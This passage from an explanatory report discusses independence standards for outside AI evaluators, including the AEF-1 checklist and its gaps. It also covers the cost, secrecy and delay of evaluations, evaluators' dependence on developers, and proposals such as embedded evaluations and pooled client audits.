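Professional standards for outside evaluators deal mainly with the evaluators' independence. In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organizations, published AEF-1. Transluce, the nonprofit research group that founded and chairs the forum, describes AEF-1 in *Governance* as a standard and checklist. AEF-1 requires that the developer have no organizational or financial control over the evaluator, and it includes a question about whether any evaluation staff also work for the developer or its direct competitors.

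Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that these rules have large gaps. The employment question covers only current jobs, whereas the journal *PNAS* asks about competing interests from the previous 48 months. One evaluator on METR's assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with Anthropic, but the checklist correctly recorded no simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for this, so readers could at least find out about the job discussions.

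Closing these gaps would reduce conflicts of interest, but an evaluator with no ties to a developer can still use a judge that makes the same mistakes as the developer's.

### Cost, secrecy, delay and dependence

Better evidence takes more time and money. The research organization RAND describes expert grading as slow and expensive, and repeating a whole improvement loop can double its cost. A builder who can't afford this can make a smaller claim. Chen and colleagues suggest that researchers who can't repeat a run should limit their claim to the one they observed. France's AI evaluation institute, in guidance summarized by UK AISI (the British government's AI Security Institute), recommends first identifying the decision the evaluation is meant to inform. If a client is choosing between two versions of an agent, a small random comparison may be more useful than a long list of benchmark scores.

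Evaluators can reasonably keep test questions secret, because publishing them lets developers train on the answers, and publishing tests about weapons or hacking can be dangerous. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends maximum transparency by default, and the British summary notes that the Canadian approach allows evaluators to withhold such sensitive details. A vendor can keep its test questions private and still disclose which judge it used, how many versions it tried and how it defined success.

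Audits also take time. If a request counts as resolved only when the customer does not return within 14 days, the result takes at least two weeks, and by then the vendor may have changed the agent. The vendor can still use its internal judge to decide what to release, and wait for the audit before advertising a number. It could also keep sending a small random share of requests to an old version to compare the two continuously, though some customers would get worse service. The vendor should state which version and dates each published figure covers.

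Evaluators' dependence on developers is harder to fix. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that developers decide who gets access to their models, and that researchers who probe those models risk losing access or facing legal threats. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says its members use outside assessments "where appropriate". According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), AI safety claims still rely entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they select.

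An evaluator who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody asks them to be. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) considers separating who pays from who evaluates. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), calls for evaluators to have full editorial control and to refuse any payment that depends on their findings. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests rotating evaluators so that they don't grow too close to a company, and warns that a developer's control over evaluators' notes could undermine the evaluators' credibility.

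Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that leading AI companies committed in September to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Apollo proposes that evaluators use this access to test developers' specific safety claims, which developers would have to state precisely enough to be proved wrong. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that badly designed outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. That could happen if a company advertised an evaluator's approval without explaining how little the evaluator had been allowed to see.

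Customer-service agents are an easier case, because the vendor's clients can check the 85% against their own records without asking for access. Several clients could also have an outside evaluator combine their results, if their contracts and privacy law allow it.
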